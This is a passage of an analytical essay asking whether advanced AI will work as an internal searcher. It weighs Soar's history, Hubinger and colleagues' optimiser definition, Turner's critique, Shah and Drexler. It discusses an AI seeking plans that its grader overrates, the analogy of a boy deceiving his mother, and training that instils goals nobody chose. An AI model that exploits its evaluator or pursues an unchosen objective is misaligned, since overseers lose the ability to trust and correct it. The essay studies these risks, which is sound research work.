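In the comments on the essay, Ivan Vendrov disputed the argument from compactness. He wrote that training tends to favour networks with small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. If trained networks were that compact, he argued, we should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but performance drops sharply after a reduction of about half. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the two kinds of simplicity may be nearly equivalent. Vendrov still became more inclined to expect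 internal search, because relaxation had convinced him that general-purpose heuristics are possible.

### Does planning make a system an agent?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between tools and agents in a way that did not depend on planning. *Tools versus agents* quotes him as saying that both kinds of AI calculate which action would maximize a chosen quantity, but a tool then reports the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool, repeated in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes.

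A later proposal instead distinguishes agents from tools by how much they plan internally. By this measure, Google Maps is partly an agent because it searches for the best route. Only a simple program that runs no search, such as the video game Pong, is purely a tool. One might apply this test to a neural network using the definition from Hubinger and colleagues, although they were defining optimisers rather than agents.

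Other writers think agency takes more than planning. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) lists planning as one of six relevant abilities, along with self-awareness, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. *Decomposing agency* divides agency into goals, awareness of the situation, the ability to plan and the ability to carry out plans, and suggests that advanced AI may let people separate these parts. A planner could then be one component of an agent without being an agent itself.

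A test for internal planning also needs a definition of search. *Searching for Search* favours thinking about the problem in terms of search, but admits that "we don't even know what 'search' is", because the range of possible search algorithms seems much wider than the usual examples suggest.

### Critics of the image

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner criticized a design in which one part of an AI proposes plans, another part grades them, and the AI aims for the highest grade. He does not object to planning itself. Suppose the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. Aiming for the highest grade gives the AI a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, and such a plan might produce no diamonds. If the AI searches over every possible plan, the search includes all the plans that the grader would misjudge.

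Turner compares two imaginary schoolboys. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, so he gains by deceiving her. The other cares about working hard. When the second boy's friends start talking about a video game, he predicts that he will be distracted in class and makes an excuse to leave. He has made a plan, but he hasn't searched for the plan with the highest rating. His values prompted him to think about the problem and shaped the few options he considered.

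Values of this kind work rather like Soar's preferences. Each influences a decision when its conditions hold, and the system has no single quantity to maximise. One of Turner's examples is practically a production rule: if a plan can easily be changed to include more diamonds, change it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, shares some of these doubts about search. A network that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't examine 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might consider ten plans, or even a million, but most of the work lies in coming up with them. But Shah does not think this makes Turner's alternative safe. Training could give the second schoolboy slightly wrong values, such as a love of difficult courses that ruins his grades, and he would pursue those values just as effectively.

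In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) keeps search but rejects the single agent that pursues goals in the world. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task. His system for engineering design has a part that talks to the client, a part that turns the client's wishes into specifications, and a core that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. The system also stores successful designs for reuse. The core could search with superhuman skill, but only through designs, not through possible actions in the world. No part has the task of improving itself or bringing about a preferred state of the world.

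Drexler also denies that stronger optimisation always makes a system more dangerous. Optimising a car for racing makes it useless for carrying passengers. Likewise, if an AI's task is limited in space and time, and its objective penalises resource use and side effects, optimising the AI further should remove abilities that the task doesn't need.

He concedes that people could assemble services into a general agent, and that agent-like behaviour could emerge without anyone intending it. In a later update, also called *Reframing superintelligence*, he acknowledges that he had envisioned specialised systems, but that a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He replies that a general model can still fill a focused role. But the model then stays within its task largely because of its further training and instructions, and no longer because it lacks other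 abilities.

### The argument from failure

Few people have used the history of classical AI in this debate. Hubinger and colleagues argue from evolution, game-playing programs and their toy model, while Turner and Drexler argue from how one might design a system. The best-known appeal to history is Sutton's essay on computing power, and it favours search. An argument from Soar and its predecessors against the search-centred image would go roughly like this:

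1. Agents with search at their centre stalled before they reached general intelligence.
2. They stalled because search was at their centre.
3. Advanced AI, as the image describes it, would resemble them in that respect.

If all this is true, an AI built as a searcher would never become very capable, and anyone trying to foresee advanced AI should picture something else.

These agents did stall, but Pengi, which made no plans, and Cyc, with its enormous store of facts, did not become general either. When almost every approach of a period fails to reach the same distant goal, one approach's failure is weak evidence against its central idea.

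The claim that search caused the stall is much harder to defend. Soar's main shortcoming was that people had to formulate its problem spaces, which must happen before search can begin. Newell's hypothesis does imply that finding a good formulation is also search, and nobody discovered how to make that search work. This failure counts against the hypothesis that all thinking is search, but it gives no reason to believe that search prevents a system from becoming general.

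The claim of resemblance fails for a related reason. If Soar stalled because it depended on hand-built problem spaces, its history counts against picturing advanced AI as a searcher only if advanced AI would share that dependence. The picture doesn't require this, and the searcher that Hubinger and colleagues describe gets its objective and its method from training. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments with Schema suggest that this difference matters. A language model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself, so no programmer had to supply the problem space, and it scored lower without its search tools.

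Soar's history still supports a narrower argument, against johnswentworth's suggestion that a system might gain general capability rapidly once it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics. Soar had something close to general-purpose search from the start, as well as subgoals and a way to store solutions, but it did not improve rapidly. He could reply that Soar lacked the heuristics and knew very little about the world. He also says that search is only one part of problem solving, which also requires gathering information and building models.

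That is a fair reply, but it still depends heavily on knowledge. Leon Lang made a similar point in the comments on the essay, where he said that to relax a problem, one must already have a suitable way of thinking about it. The grocery shopper knows that her free time is a tight constraint and that the space in her car is not. Ohlsson complained that Newell and Simon never explained where that sort of understanding comes from. Soar's history is a good reason to doubt that adding search to a system will make it general, but it is little evidence about whether a system that already knows a great deal will also search.

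### The argument from revival

Other people draw the opposite conclusion from recent AI. Reasoning models improve when they have more time to try things out, so perhaps Newell and Simon were right, and the search-centred image is right too. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) quote Sutton on the power of search and learning, show OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and list chain of thought (writing out reasoning steps) as a search method. In an online debate about the image, one participant found it ironic that Shah had called search inefficient, given how much AI researchers now expected from this kind of reasoning.

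The results refute the idea that search is a dead end. Tree search greatly improved GPT-4's results at the Game of 24, and GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it reasoned for longer. But these results are far from enough to justify picturing advanced AI as centred on search.

Longer reasoning isn't always search. A model may write out a long calculation without considering an alternative at any step, as a person does in routine subtraction. Listing chain of thought as a search method makes such a calculation count as search by definition. Newell and Simon did much the same when they counted a faultless piece of algebra as search with a branching factor of one.

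Search also depended heavily on the knowledge already in the model. The tree search that did so well with GPT-4 solved far fewer puzzles with the weaker GPT-3.5. This fits Shah's view that most of the work is producing good candidates.

Shah stood by his remark. He wrote that he had always expected systems to get better results by thinking longer, but that the strong picture of AI as a searcher requires an explicitly represented goal, such that replacing the goal would redirect the whole search. His opponent answered that a reasoning model is easy to redirect by changing the prompt or the program that checks its answers. Shah agreed that this was true of near-future systems, and added that if it remained true all the way to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to be a problem.

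Shah's last remark points to a weakness in the argument from revival. People who worry about a searching AI mostly fear that training will give it a goal nobody chose. A model that searches for a solution to whatever problem its user sets is a searcher, but its search is not evidence of such a goal. The success of reasoning models supports Newell and Simon's more modest idea that a problem solver with limited knowledge does better if it can try alternatives.

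### A practised agent and the test for search

Soar's learning mechanism is a problem for any test that identifies agents by their internal search. When Soar uses look-ahead to break a tie in the eight puzzle, it is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. After enough practice, its chunks determine the choice and it no longer searches, but it makes the same kinds of move towards the same goal. R1-Soar changed in the same way when practice cut its decisions on a repeated order from 1,731 to seven.

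Under a test for internal search, Soar would therefore count as an agent before practice and a tool afterwards, although practice only made it faster at reaching the same goals. Theo-Agent is an even clearer case because its learned rules did not include the goal they served. Someone who inspected only those rules would have found neither a search nor an objective.

| Question | Before practice | After practice |
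|---|---|---|
| Does the system carry out the action it chooses, as in Karnofsky's distinction? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it search for options that score well on an internal objective? | Yes | No |
| Does its behaviour serve a recognisable goal? | Yes | Yes |

One could save the test by broadening the definition of search to include the practised Soar, but the test would then no longer separate agents from tools. The practised Soar still has several legal moves in working memory and picks the one with the best preference, which is a kind of comparison. If that counts as search, many simple programs that choose the top item from a list also search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

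A much better defence rests on how a system behaves when its stored responses run out. If a practised Soar meets a position that its chunks don't cover, it will reach an impasse and start searching again. An inspector should therefore look for the capacity to search, whether or not the system is using it at the time. If someone removed that capacity and left only the chunks, the result would be a different kind of system, one that could not find a new route to its goal when the old one was blocked. This is close to why Hubinger and colleagues care about optimisers, which can adapt at once to situations their training never covered and may pursue the wrong objective there.

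This defence preserves much of the test but makes it harder to carry out, because a capacity that a system seldom uses is easy to miss. Even in the chess network, researchers had to select difficult positions to find evidence of look-ahead. People, too, may search less than the image implies. In a separate exchange with Shah, Wentworth remarked that most people mostly "operate out of cache".

Stored rules can also work in more unfamiliar situations than the defence assumes. Soar's 61 rules for the eight puzzle worked without any search from starting positions it had never practised, and even for different goal patterns. A system made entirely of such rules could pursue a goal competently in many situations it had not met in training. So although finding search inside a system is good evidence that it can adapt, failing to find it is poor evidence that the system has no goal. Hubinger and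 colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Choosing a move and choosing a future

Soar's search was also much more limited than the kind in the search-centred image. At a tie, it compares only the operators that its rules have proposed for the current state, and it stops as soon as its preferences settle the choice. An unbounded searcher would instead choose

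p* = the plan p in Π with the highest U(p),

where Π is the set of all possible plans and U measures how well the outcome of a plan meets the goal. With three options at each of ten steps, Π contains 59,049 sequences. Soar's hill climbing would score at most 30 boards over the same ten steps, and it can miss the shortest solution because it never compares complete ones.

Turner's objection is much stronger against one of the two kinds of search than against the other. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but receives an excellent rating. If a system compares three plans picked at random, there is about a 0.03% chance that they include a disastrous one. If it compares 100,000, it will almost certainly find at least one and will probably choose it.

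Even if advanced AI will search, it therefore need not look for the best of all possible futures. Drexler's design system also suggests distinguishing how many options a system compares from what those options are. It might compare millions of bridge designs without ever considering what else it could do in the world.

However, Soar's search was local largely because of the rules people gave it. With other rules, the same decision procedure performed depth-first search and minimax, and its subgoals could nest to any depth. Someone could have written rules that made Soar compare all 59,049 sequences, and the main obstacle would have been the time it took. Faster computers reduce that obstacle, and comparing more plans can yield a better one. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve and the system can rate them accurately, the best of three plans is on average 0.8 standard deviations better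 than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 better. The returns diminish, and they shrink further if the ratings are unreliable, but in a competitive field even a small improvement may justify the extra computation.

Shah's point about where plans come from is a more serious difficulty. In the example of the disastrous plan, the system picks its plans at random, but a trained network does not. Training has adjusted it many times to produce plans that score well, so the three plans it considers may be as strongly selected as the winner of an enormous search. If the scoring during training was flawed, all three may share the flaw. People wrote the eight puzzle's operators and scoring rule, and anyone could read them, but in a neural network training produces most of the equivalents. Counting the plans that a system compares before it acts therefore gives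 little idea of how strongly its behaviour has been selected, or for what.
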